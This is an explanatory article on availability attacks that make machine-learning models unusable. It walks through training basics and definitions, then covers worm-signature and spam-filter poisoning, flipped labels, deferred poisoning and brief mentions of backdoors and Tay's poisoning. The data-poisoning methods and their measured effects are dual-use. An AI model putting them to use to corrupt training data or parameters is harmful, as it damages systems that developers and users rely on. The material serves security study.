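# Attacks that make a machine-learning model unusable through its training data or its parameters

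## How a model learns, and what training needs in order to succeed

An availability attack on a machine-learning model aims to make the model useless for all or most inputs, whereas other attacks try to steer its output on a few chosen inputs. In computer security, availability means that a system works when its users need it. The attacker may add noisy, contradictory or specially computed examples to the training data, or may break into the system around the model and change its parameters, its architecture or the code that trains it. Training may then never settle, or it may settle on a model that makes too many mistakes to be worth running. Both methods interfere with the same fairly simple procedure, which this section introduces using five points on a line.

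### From an input to a decision

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, or a picture of a handwritten digit as one of the ten digits. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes next-word prediction in a large language model as the same kind of task, with one class for every word in the vocabulary.

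The numbers that determine how a classifier turns an input into an answer are its parameters, usually written θ. Training is the search for good values of θ. In logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, an input consisting of a single number x needs only two parameters, a weight w and a bias b. The classifier computes z = w·x + b and then squeezes z into a probability with the sigmoid function:

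p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives p = 0.5, a large positive z gives a value near 1, and a large negative z gives a value near 0. This p is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the correct label is 1. The classifier predicts 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Logistic regression is tiny by current standards, but Jurafsky and Martin point out that a neural network amounts to many such classifiers stacked on top of each other, and the same basic training method works for both.

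The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one answer to another. With one input number, it is a single point, x = −b/w, so a classifier with w = 2 and b = −6 switches at x = 3. With two input numbers, the boundary of a logistic regression is a straight line, while a neural network's boundary can take almost any shape.

### Loss, gradient and one training step

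Training needs a measure of how wrong the current parameters are, called the loss. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a classifier gives a film review a 0.70 probability of being positive. If the review is positive, the loss is 0.36. If it is negative, the correct label had a probability of only 0.30, and the loss is 1.2.

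The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Moving every parameter against its slope should therefore lower the loss, at least for a small enough move. Stochastic gradient descent does this over and over. At each step it draws a random batch of training examples (512 or 1,024 are typical sizes), computes the gradient for each one, and updates the parameters:

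θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · (average gradient of the batch)

The learning rate η, also called the step size, sets how far each update moves the parameters. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam adjust the step separately for each parameter, but they also start from the batch gradient.

In the gradient for logistic regression, the slope for the weight is the error times the input, (p − y)·x, where y is the correct label. The slope for the bias is the error, p − y.

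An example training set has five points. Those at −2, −1 and 0 have label 0, and those at 2 and 3 have label 1. Both parameters start at zero, so every point gets p = 0.5 and the average loss is 0.693. All five points form one batch, and η is 1.

| x | label y | p before | error p − y | error × x | p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.5 | −1.0 | 0.15 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.29 |
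| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.91 |

The errors average 0.1 and the products average −0.8, so the new bias is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 and the new weight is 0 − (−0.8) = 0.8. The boundary is now at 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, between the two groups, so the classifier gets all five points right. The average loss drops to 0.29.

### Measuring the result

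A model with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well it will do on new ones. Developers therefore hold some examples back from training and measure test accuracy, the share of these that the model gets right. A model that answers 40 out of 50 correctly has a test accuracy of 80%. In poisoning research, the test examples are normally clean. For instance, *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates the damage on fresh data from the same source as the clean training set. A drop in accuracy on clean test examples reflects harm to ordinary users, not merely the model's failure to fit the attacker's examples.

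The natural baseline for a model's accuracy is chance level, the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% with two equally common classes and 10% with ten. When one class is much more common than the others, a useless model can still have high accuracy. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a company searching a million tweets for the 100 that mention its pies. A classifier that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of the 100.

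### Convergence, divergence and stall

A toy loss with one parameter shows three of the ways training can end. Let the loss be w², whose slope is 2w, and start at w = 1.

A model has converged when further steps no longer change it much, because the average gradient is near zero. With η = 0.25, each step halves w, so w goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and so on towards the minimum at 0.

Training diverges when the loss or the parameters keep growing instead of settling. With η = 1.5, each step overshoots the minimum and lands twice as far away on the other side, so w goes 1, −2, 4, −8 and the loss goes 1, 4, 16, 64.

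Training stalls when it continues but makes little or no progress. For example, with η = 0.000001, w falls only to 0.998 after a thousand steps.

The first case differs from the second in the step size η relative to the curvature of the loss. If λ is the curvature at the minimum (the largest curvature, when there are many parameters), the minimum becomes unstable once η exceeds 2/λ. For w², the curvature is 2, so the limit is 1.

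Logistic regression behaves a little differently, depending on the data. When a boundary can separate the two labels perfectly, as in the five-point example, no finite parameters are best, because a larger weight always slightly raises the model's confidence in the correct labels. Meng, Orvieto and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, summarise the known result that, at any step size, the weights grow without limit while the boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. In the example, the boundary would move slowly towards x = 1, halfway between 0 and 2.

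With a second point at x = 3, this time with label 0, no boundary can classify every point correctly. The best parameters become finite, and the step size starts to matter. As Meng and colleagues raised the step size past the limit in their experiments, training cycled between two states, then among more, and finally became chaotic. Two examples with the same input and opposite labels are enough to produce the two-state cycle. Staying below the limit does not guarantee that training will settle, because they also constructed datasets on which training still cycles from some starting points.

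When large neural networks are trained, the gradient often does not get close to zero, even though that is the goal. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports experiments in which the size of the gradient hardly fell during training of the language model GPT-2 and rose during training on the image collection ImageNet, even though both models kept improving. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022) note in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* that the weights themselves often oscillate indefinitely.

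In practice, people mostly watch the loss to judge whether training has converged. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines convergence as loss values changing very little or not at all, but warns that in deep learning the loss may stay flat for many steps before it falls. You therefore can't tell from a short stretch of flat loss whether a run has converged or stalled. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the loss commonly goes up and down over short spans while falling over long ones, so only a sustained rise is good evidence of divergence.

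Training can also converge on a poor model. Suppose every input in the training set appears twice, once with each label. If training starts at w = 0 and b = 0, the errors cancel exactly and the average gradient is zero. Training has then already converged, on a classifier that gives every input a probability of 0.5.

### What an attacker can take away

Training needs labels that agree often enough for the model to learn from them. Meng and colleagues analyse a case equivalent to n examples with the same input, where n − 1 have one label and one has the other. The best probability for the majority label is (n − 1)/n. With nine labels against one, this is 0.9, so the model is less confident than it would be without the conflicting label but still gives the right answer.

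When a model has to fit many inputs with few parameters, wrong labels move its decision boundary as well as lowering its confidence. In the five-point example, changing the label at x = 3 from 1 to 0 and repeating the first step gives a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.8 and moves the boundary from 0.125 to 1.5. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, illustrate the same effect in two dimensions, where flipped labels skew the line separating pictures of dogs from pictures of parrots. They say such attacks are possible because many developers collect data from the internet or other untrusted sources, since gathering and labelling it in a controlled setting is slow and expensive.

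The average gradient also has to point roughly downhill. According to *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), individual steps may well increase the loss, but training can still approach a minimum if the direction is downhill on average. Gradients from most examples point in similar directions far from the minimum but conflict close to it, and progress slows in what the same work calls a "region of confusion".

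A plain average, however, does not protect against extreme values. If nine gradients equal −1 and a tenth equals +100, the average is +9.1 and the update goes the wrong way. In logistic regression the error p − y never exceeds 1 in size, so a single training example can pull that hard only if its input is very large. (Google's glossary mentions that outliers sometimes make weights overflow during training.) A participant in shared training who sends in a gradient instead of data faces no such limit unless the system imposes one.

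Finally, the parameters must be the ones that training produced, and the code must be what the developers wrote. Reversing the sign of the trained weight in the example, from 0.8 to −0.8, leaves the model correct on only one of the five points. Replacing the minus sign in the update rule with a plus makes every step increase the loss instead of reducing it.

Changing a model's parameters directly can do far more damage than poisoning its training data, at least compared with the data attacks of a few years ago. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) compared the two on a small image network that read handwritten digits with 99.13% accuracy. Adding poisoned examples amounting to 3% of the clean data reduced accuracy to 98.02%. Overwriting the parameters reduced it to 12.98%, close to the chance level of 10%. The overwriting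 attack could change the parameters by up to their own overall size, and the poison shifted them by about three quarters of that, so the attacks differed much more in damage than in how far they moved the parameters. The overwriting attack also requires access to the parameters, which someone who only supplies data does not have.

### Two ways to count the poison

The poisoning ratio states how much poisoned data the attacker contributes, and researchers count it in two ways. Lu and colleagues use both and keep them apart. Their ε is the amount of poisoned data relative to the clean data, and their λ is its share of the whole mixture:

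λ = ε / (1 + ε)

Adding 30 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones gives ε = 3% and λ = 30/1,030, or about 2.9%. Suya and colleagues also count relative to the clean data and use 3%, following earlier work. They call an attack effective only if it raises the error by more than this ratio, which here means more than three percentage points.

Papers use ε for different quantities. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, use it for the poisoned share of the whole mixture, which Lu and colleagues call λ. Confusing the two conventions makes little difference at 3%, but 50% means one poisoned example for every two clean ones when measured relative to the clean data, and one for every clean one when measured as a share of the mixture.

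## What counts as an availability attack on a model

Security researchers traditionally sort attacks by whether they violate confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (a system does what it should and nobody has tampered with it) or availability. For example, stealing a company's spam filter violates confidentiality. Getting the filter to let through one particular scam violates its integrity, and making it so unreliable that the company switches it off violates its availability.

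An attack counts as an availability attack if the attacker's goal is to make the model unusable, whatever the method. An attacker could also use poisoned data, false gradients or overwritten parameters to change a single answer, but that would be a different kind of attack.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define an availability breakdown as deliberate interference that disrupts "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. This definition covers more than breaking a model, since slowing down the server would also count. They describe availability poisoning more narrowly, as an attack that typically degrades the model on all inputs, whereas targeted and backdoor poisoning affect only a small set.

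An older definition, in *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), classifies attacks by type of error. Integrity attacks work through false negatives, where a filter accepts something harmful, and availability attacks usually work through false positives, where it blocks something harmless. This suits spam filters and virus scanners, but it's hard to apply to a model that classifies handwritten digits, because no digit is harmful. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an availability attack as one that compromises normal operation and so denies service to legitimate users. All of these definitions include an attack that makes a filter block everyone's mail, but they classify some of the cases below differently.

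### What the attacker controls and knows

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that an attacker might have. Four of them bear on how a model comes to have the parameters it has:

- Control of training data lets the attacker insert or modify some of the examples.
- Control of labels lets the attacker also decide what the correct answer to those examples is supposed to be. Often someone else decides. For instance, anyone can submit files to some malware-analysis services, but antivirus tools label them. Researchers call an attack without control of labels "clean-label".
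- Control of the model lets the attacker change the parameters directly, or send malicious updates in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and a central server combines their updates.
- Control of source code lets the attacker alter the training program or a library that it depends on, such as its random number generator.

The other two capabilities are changing the inputs to a finished model and sending it queries. Neither changes the model itself, unless the developer later trains on those inputs.

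Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user can see. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Knowing more can partly make up for having less poisoned data. Flipping labels requires almost no knowledge but may take a lot of poisoned data, while computing especially harmful examples may require access to the model and its data. An attacker without that access can train a similar model, compute the poisoned examples against it, and hope they also work on the real one. White-box experiments are useful for testing defences against the worst case, but they don't show what a typical attacker could do.

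### Worm signatures and spam

*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) described an attack on Polygraph, a security system that learned to recognise worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer). Polygraph compared suspicious network traffic with ordinary traffic and produced a signature, a set of byte strings that a firewall could use to block the worm. Some worms change most of their code with every copy, so Polygraph looked for the few bytes that had to stay the same for the worm to work.

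In the attack, the worm sends a decoy with each real copy of itself. The decoy looks suspicious enough for Polygraph to collect but doesn't contain the essential bytes. Polygraph groups similar traffic before it looks for common strings. Because each decoy shares some random strings with its own worm copy, Polygraph tends to pair the two instead of grouping the worm copies together, and the resulting signature misses the essential bytes.

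Second, Polygraph also gives each string a score:

score = log( share of suspicious traffic containing it / share of ordinary traffic containing it )

The decoys contain overlapping fragments of a phrase that occurs in perhaps 5% to 20% of ordinary traffic, such as the name and version of a web browser. Each fragment gets its own score, so an ordinary request that contains the whole phrase gets the scores of all the fragments and can have a higher total than the worm. In one test, the highest threshold that caught every worm also flagged 11.74% of ordinary traffic, and any higher threshold missed every worm.

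Polygraph's designers had reported that it could tolerate at least 80% ordinary noise in the suspicious traffic. With one decoy for each worm copy, 50% of that traffic was poisoned, and the attack defeated all three of Polygraph's signature types at once in 44% of runs with one choice of phrases and 20% with another. Perdisci and colleagues say one decoy per copy was enough to prevent useful signatures most of the time, but these results are more mixed. With two decoys per copy, 67% of the traffic was poisoned, and the figures rose to 62% and 85%. The researchers tested their own reconstruction of Polygraph because the original software wasn't public.

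In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, did something similar to SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Leaving out a correction for words it has rarely seen, the formula is:

score = (share of spam containing the word) / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

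The attacker sends spam stuffed with words that people use in legitimate mail. The filter trains on these emails as spam, which raises the words' scores. Suppose there are 5,000 spam emails and 5,000 legitimate ones, and a word appears in 5 of the spam emails and 50 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09. After 101 attack emails containing the word, its score is 0.68, so it now counts as evidence of spam. A word ten times as common in both kinds of mail only goes from 0.09 to 0.23. The attack therefore mostly affects rarer words, and a dictionary contains many of them.

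Nelson and colleagues assumed that the organisation retrains its spam filter periodically, for example every week, and that the attacker can write the body of an email but can't choose its label. In the simplest version of the attack, each email contained an English dictionary of 98,568 words. A better version used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a collection of online discussion groups, because these included slang and misspellings. When they added 101 such emails to a training set of 10,000 (1%), the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

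That 1% is a little misleading, because the attack emails were very long. At λ = 2%, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original emails, so the attacker had written about 86% of the text. A filter that ignored very long emails might have prevented much of the damage.

The 36% error rate on legitimate mail also shows why chance level isn't always the right standard for "useless". The attack had little effect on how the filter handled spam, so if half of all mail is spam and the filter still catches nearly all of it, its overall accuracy is about 82%, well above the 50% of random guessing. But few people would keep a filter that misclassifies more than a third of their legitimate mail.

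Vassilev and colleagues classify both the worm attack and the spam attack as white-box. That label seems too strong for the spam attack. Its designers had to understand how such filters learn, but the dictionary version requires no knowledge of the victim's mail except its language.

They also call the 2006 worm attack the first known poisoning attack, but at least one candidate is earlier. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), in 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd of Dalhousie University added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the percentage of messages marked as spam that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

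### Attacks that are easy to confuse with it

Several other attacks use the same methods or have similar effects:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Training data | Most answers |
| Targeted poisoning | Training data | Answers to a few chosen inputs |
| Backdoor | Training data, parameters or code | Answers to inputs that contain a trigger |
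| Evasion | An input to the finished model | The answer to that input |
| Server overload | Traffic to the server | Nobody can reach the model |
| Sponge attack | Inputs to the finished model | Answers become slow and expensive |

Besides indiscriminate poisoning, Nelson and colleagues tested a "focused" attack, in which a company bidding for a contract wants the customer's spam filter to block a rival's bid. The company fills spam with words that the bid is likely to contain. With 300 attack emails added to an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who correctly guessed 30% of the words could change how the filter classified 60% of the target emails. Nelson and colleagues call this a targeted availability attack because the filter blocks legitimate mail. But if the filter still works for all other mail, it remains usable, and the attack is better described as targeted poisoning.

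Overloading a server is an attack on availability in the ordinary sense, but it has nothing to do with machine learning, since an attacker could do the same to any website. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity.

Sponge attacks, also called energy-latency attacks, come close to being availability attacks on a model. Hardware and software use shortcuts to run models quickly, and the attacker looks for inputs on which these shortcuts don't help. The model then takes longer, uses far more energy and heats up the hardware. The attacker only needs query access. NIST's taxonomy includes these attacks under availability, which makes sense if availability means timely service. However, a sponge attack doesn't change the parameters, so the model works as well as before once the queries stop, whereas a poisoned model stays bad until somebody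 replaces or repairs it.

### Hard cases

Some industrial plants use machine learning to detect cyberattacks on their control systems. Normal sensor readings drift as a plant operates, so operators often retrain the detector on recent data. While that data is being collected, an attacker can imitate the signals that corrupted sensors will produce in a later attack. The detector learns to treat these signals as normal and misses the attack when it comes.

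Vassilev and colleagues list this as availability poisoning. Under Barreno and colleagues' rule, it would be an integrity attack, because the harm comes from false negatives. Neither classification seems right in every case. The attack is targeted poisoning if the detector misses only the sabotage that the attacker prepared for, since the plant can still detect other attacks. If the detector now misses nearly all attacks, it's useless for its only job even if it never raises a false alarm, so the attack is better classed as availability poisoning. NIST's example sounds more like targeted poisoning, since the attacker imitates particular signals.

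The same doubt applies to the worm attack. Perdisci and colleagues simulated only one worm, so their experiments don't show whether Polygraph would also have failed to produce signatures for other worms.

An attack that makes a language model output gibberish only after a certain phrase is a backdoor, because the model still works normally for everyone who doesn't type the phrase. Vassilev and colleagues likewise classify degenerate output after a trigger as targeted poisoning. But the classification depends on how rare the trigger is. If it were a word as common as "the", the model would be useless for most English prompts, and it would be reasonable to call this an availability attack.

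The most difficult case is a model that works when the developer tests it and fails when people use it. He, Tian and colleagues, in *Deferred Poisoning*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2026, make small changes to training images so that the resulting model becomes oversensitive to noise. When an input changes by a small amount h, the loss changes by roughly:

slope · h + ½ · curvature · h²

On an image that the model handles well, the slope is often close to zero, so the curvature matters most. With h = 0.1, a curvature of 2 adds only 0.01 to the loss, but a curvature of 200 adds 1. (This is how the loss bends when the input changes. The curvature that limits the step size during training is how it bends when the parameters change.)

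To produce the poison, He and colleagues alternate between two steps. They train a model on both the original and the altered images, then adjust the alterations to increase the curvature around each image while keeping the loss low. A real image has thousands of input numbers, so they measure curvature by the sum of the squares of all the second derivatives. In practice, they use an approximation that takes less computation. Victims who train on the altered images get a model with the same weakness, even if its architecture is different. The attacker needs access to the entire training set but doesn't need to know the victim's model.

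On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, an image network trained on clean data had an accuracy of 89%, which fell to 80% on test images with added random Gaussian noise. The same network trained on poisoned data had an accuracy of 75%, which fell to 45% with noise. A standard evasion method that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range lowered accuracy more than the noise did, to 65% for the clean network and 14% for the poisoned one.

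These effects are large, but the attack wasn't very stealthy on CIFAR-10 because it also lowered accuracy without noise by 14 percentage points. It was much better hidden on TinyImageNet, a larger image collection, where one network's accuracy was 72% with or without the poison. The poison made that network easier to fool with deliberate changes, but random noise was tested only on CIFAR-10. He and colleagues therefore haven't shown a model that gets a normal validation score and then fails badly on random noise.

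Whether deferred poisoning is an availability attack depends on where people use the model. A poisoned network that reads clean scans might remain useful, but a similar weakness could make a model unusable in a car's camera, which has to deal with rain and fog. If the model fails only when someone deliberately alters an input, the poisoning is better seen as preparation for evasion.

### The argument that visible attacks don't matter much

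There is a fairly good argument for not worrying about availability attacks:

1. An availability attack lowers the model's measured accuracy.
2. Developers measure accuracy before they deploy a model.
3. Once developers have caught the fault, they can restore service cheaply.

Vassilev et al. accept much of this. They write that availability poisoning is "usually detectable" through standard performance metrics, because it makes them drop sharply. He et al. argue that traditional poisoning is less threatening than people think, since a gap between training and validation performance reveals it. (Unlearnable examples, which are images altered to prevent models from learning from them, have the same weakness.) Cinà et al. point out that even customers who outsource all of their training can check the result on their own validation data. The attacker also seems to face a trade-off, because the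 more an attack reduces accuracy, the easier it is to notice.

The first premise depends on the test data being clean. Developers may hold back part of the data they collected as a test set, so if the source is polluted, both the training and test data will be too. If an attacker swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout the collection, a model could mislabel every cat and dog and still score 100% on the test.

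This is an extreme case, though, and a small amount of poison in the test set hides very little. If λ is now the poisoned share of the test set:

measured accuracy = (1 − λ) · accuracy on clean examples + λ · accuracy on poisoned examples

Suppose an attack reduces accuracy on clean examples from 95% to 60%, and the model agrees with the attacker's label on every poisoned example. If the attacker supplies a fraction λ = 3% of the test set, the measured accuracy is 61.2%, which any developer expecting 95% would notice. To raise the measured accuracy to 95%, the attacker would have to supply 87.5% of the test set, or break in and replace the test set.

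Deferred poisoning is a more serious problem for the first premise, because it can work even when the test set is clean. Testing on noisy images as well would probably expose it. Developers also need to know what accuracy to expect. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 75% looks suspicious next to 89%, but a developer training a model for a new task may have no accuracy figure to compare against.

Continual retraining is the main problem for the second premise, because a single test before release doesn't cover later versions of the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe three real incidents in which attackers relied on updates after release. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. Spammers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, someone submitted variants of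 a ransomware program so that the service would misclassify that ransomware family.

These incidents show that attackers can reach a model through its updates, but they aren't clear examples of availability attacks. The Gmail and VirusTotal attackers wanted harmful material to get through, while Tay could still talk but became unusable because of what it said. Ordinary poisoning, at least, also has a fairly simple remedy. Developers can repeat the test before each update and keep the old version if the new one fails.

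The third premise is plausible for a spam filter that an organisation retrains every week, since the organisation can go back to last week's version. But a new model has no earlier version to go back to. Its developers have to find the poison before they train again, because the same data would probably produce another bad model. If they only test at the end, they lose the whole run. Ten evenly spaced tests could reduce the loss to about a tenth, provided the damage shows up by the first one. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, saying that catching an attack during testing or deployment may be "less desirable" than preventing it during training.

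Failures can also do harm that isn't financial. Barreno and colleagues think undetected failures can be even riskier than detected ones, but they note that users who detect a failure may lose confidence in a system and abandon it. In the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, the spammer wants users to abandon the filter. Users have to notice that it is losing their legitimate mail, because otherwise they have no reason to switch it off and let the spam through.

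## What noise and contradictory labels do to training

The simplest way to poison a dataset is to give some of its examples the wrong labels. Training normally converges even when the same input appears with two different labels. The resulting model is less certain than it would have been, but it often still gives the right answers.

### One input, two labels

Suppose a training set consists of 100 copies of one input. The correct label is 1, but 30 of the copies have the label 0. The model can't tell the copies apart, so it has to give all of them the same probability p of having label 1. Its average cross-entropy loss is:

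L(p) = −0.7 · ln(p) − 0.3 · ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve, −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), is zero only at p = 0.7. The loss there is about 0.61 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural), and further training can't lower it. If all 100 labels were correct, training could bring the loss as close to zero as the developer wanted.

The model outputs 0.7, which is above 0.5, so it still predicts 1. On a correctly labelled test copy, its accuracy is 100% and its loss is 0.36. Its training loss can be mistaken for a sign of failure, because the floor of 0.61 is close to the 0.69 of a model that answers 0.5 to everything.

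The model also meets the definition of convergence. At p = 0.7, each of the 70 correct examples has an error p − y of −0.3, and each of the 30 wrong ones has an error of +0.7. These add up to −21 and +21, so the average gradient is zero. A random batch rarely contains exactly 30% wrong labels, so the parameters keep moving a little. The average error typically differs from zero by about 0.08 in a batch of 32 and by about 0.02 in a batch of 512. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training makes the parameter movements smaller.

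Only a very high learning rate would prevent training from settling here. If the bias is the only parameter, the curvature at the minimum is p(1 − p) = 0.21, so the minimum becomes unstable at learning rates above 2/0.21, or about 9.5. Meng and colleagues proved that a one-parameter logistic regression converges from any starting point if the learning rate is less than half this limit. Developers normally use learning rates well below 1.

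The floor exists only because the inputs are identical. If they differ slightly, a large network may memorise each wrong label, and its training loss can then fall towards zero.

### How flipped labels weaken the signal

Wrong labels also slow training down. Let p now stand for the flip rate, the chance that a label is wrong. A fresh binary model gives every input a probability of one half. For an example whose correct label is 1, the error is −0.5 if the label is right and +0.5 if somebody has flipped it, so the expected error is:

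(1 − p) · (−0.5) + p · (+0.5) = −0.5 · (1 − 2p)

In logistic regression, an example's gradient is its error times its input. When the model gives both labels equal probability, as it does when its weights start at zero, randomly flipping a fraction p of the labels multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 2p, whether the correct label is 0 or 1. At p = 0.3, 40% of the gradient is left. It is zero only at p = 1/2, where the labels are random. Above 1/2 it reverses, and the model learns to give the wrong answers.

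In the earlier example with five points on a line, the first training step gave a weight of 0.8 and a bias of −0.1. With a flip rate of 0.3, the average step would give 0.32 and −0.04. On average, random flips shrink both numbers by the same factor, so the step gets smaller but keeps its direction, and the boundary stays at 0.125.

Chance can still skew any single batch, and this matters more as the signal gets weaker. The last column below shows how many copies of an input a batch must contain for a fresh model's expected error to be two standard deviations from zero.

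| Flip rate p | Loss floor (nats) | Remaining signal, 1 − 2p | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 21 |
| 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 396 |
| 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.02 | about 10,000 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | no number is enough |

The factor 1 − 2p applies only at the start of training, while the model predicts one half for every input. Later, the expected error on an input with correct label 1 is the predicted probability minus (1 − p). This error is zero when the model predicts 1 − p, which is the 0.7 found above for a flip rate of 0.3.

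### Deep networks trained mostly on wrong labels

It's less obvious that a deep network can cope with this, because its loss has many flat regions and poor local minima, and a run might get stuck in one after enough steps in the wrong direction. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested this in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) by keeping all the clean examples and adding others with random labels. They mostly reused the clean images, so the same photograph could appear once with its correct label and ten times with random ones.

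A small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, still reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every clean one. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every clean one. On ImageNet, an 18-layer network trained with five random labels for every clean one had the correct class among its top five guesses 70% of the time. Simpler models did worse. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, fell to 40% accuracy on MNIST, still far above the chance level of 10%.

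With 100 random labels per clean one, ε is 10,000% and λ is 99%. But with ten classes, a tenth of the random labels are correct by chance, so 90 of every 101 labels, or 89.1%, are wrong. This is just below the 90% at which the correct label stops being the most common, if the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes. For K classes, that threshold is a flip rate of (K − 1)/K, which is 50% with two classes.

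*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain deep networks can reach the best possible accuracy at any flip rate below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. The result holds as the amount of training data grows without limit, so it doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy when a network is trained on a finite dataset.

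Rolnick and colleagues suggest that this happens because random labels roughly cancel out within a batch. In their experiments, larger batches made training more robust to noise. When they simulated an infinitely large batch by computing the average effect of the random labels exactly, accuracy didn't fall as they added noise. The noise made the gradient smaller but didn't change its direction, much like the factor 1 − 2p in the two-class case.

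Training can tolerate some unevenness in the noise. With 20 noisy labels per clean one, Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong labels more common than others, and accuracy stayed about the same until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. Random labels on images of pure static did no noticeable harm. Of the kinds of noise they compared on CIFAR-10, wrong labels on the dataset's own images did the most damage.

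These results have two limits. The networks needed enough clean data, and more of it as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, they needed 2,000 clean examples with ten random labels per clean label, and 10,000 with fifty. Second, an attacker who flips existing labels also reduces the number of correct labels, which Rolnick and colleagues found more destructive than adding noisy ones.

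They also chose the best learning rate separately for each noise level. On CIFAR-10, training at the rate that worked best on clean data became unstable once they added noise. A developer who doesn't adjust the learning rate could therefore see a run fail on data the same network could have learned from.

The main evidence against the general picture comes from language models. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) found that inserting random tokens (the units of text these models predict) into the training text made some runs diverge. None of their runs on clean text with the same settings diverged.

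### When an attacker chooses the errors

Random label errors cancel because they don't shift the model in a common direction, but an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can make the errors shift it the same way.

We can measure how far a poisoned gradient still points the right way by multiplying each of its entries by the matching entry of the clean gradient and adding the results. If the total is negative, a small step using the poisoned gradient will increase the loss on the clean data. For the five points on a line, the clean gradient is −0.8 for the weight and 0.1 for the bias, so its total with itself is 0.65.

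Flipping one of the five labels at random reduces the total to 0.39 on average, which is 60% of the original, as the factor 1 − 2p predicts for p = 0.2. Flipping the label at x = 3 reduces it to 0.19, or 29%. If the attacker flips the labels at both 3 and −2, the total becomes −0.15, and training moves in the wrong direction. Random flips would have to hit more than half of the labels to make the total negative on average.

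In 1993, Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a limit on how many such errors any learning algorithm can tolerate. In their model, each example has a fixed chance of being an error, and the attacker decides what the erroneous examples look like. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule and the state of the learning algorithm. If the learner wants an error rate below ε in each class, whatever the distribution of the data, the share of malicious examples has to be below:

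ε / (1 + ε)

Here ε is the error rate that the learner wants, although the formula looks like the one for converting between the two poisoning ratios. For ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.1/1.1 = 1/11, or about 9.1%.

The proof uses contradictory labels. For example, a spam filter might be trained on 1,000 spam emails, including 100 watch adverts, and 1,000 legitimate emails, including 100 newsletters. The attacker adds 100 newsletters labelled as spam and 100 watch adverts labelled as legitimate. The attacker has then supplied one eleventh of the emails in each class, and newsletters and watch adverts each appear equally often under both labels.

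Another user might consider newsletters spam and welcome watch adverts. An attacker could give this user's filter the same data. No algorithm can determine from this data which user's preferences to follow, however many examples it gets. If it follows the wrong user's preferences, it misclassifies 10% of the genuine mail of each kind.

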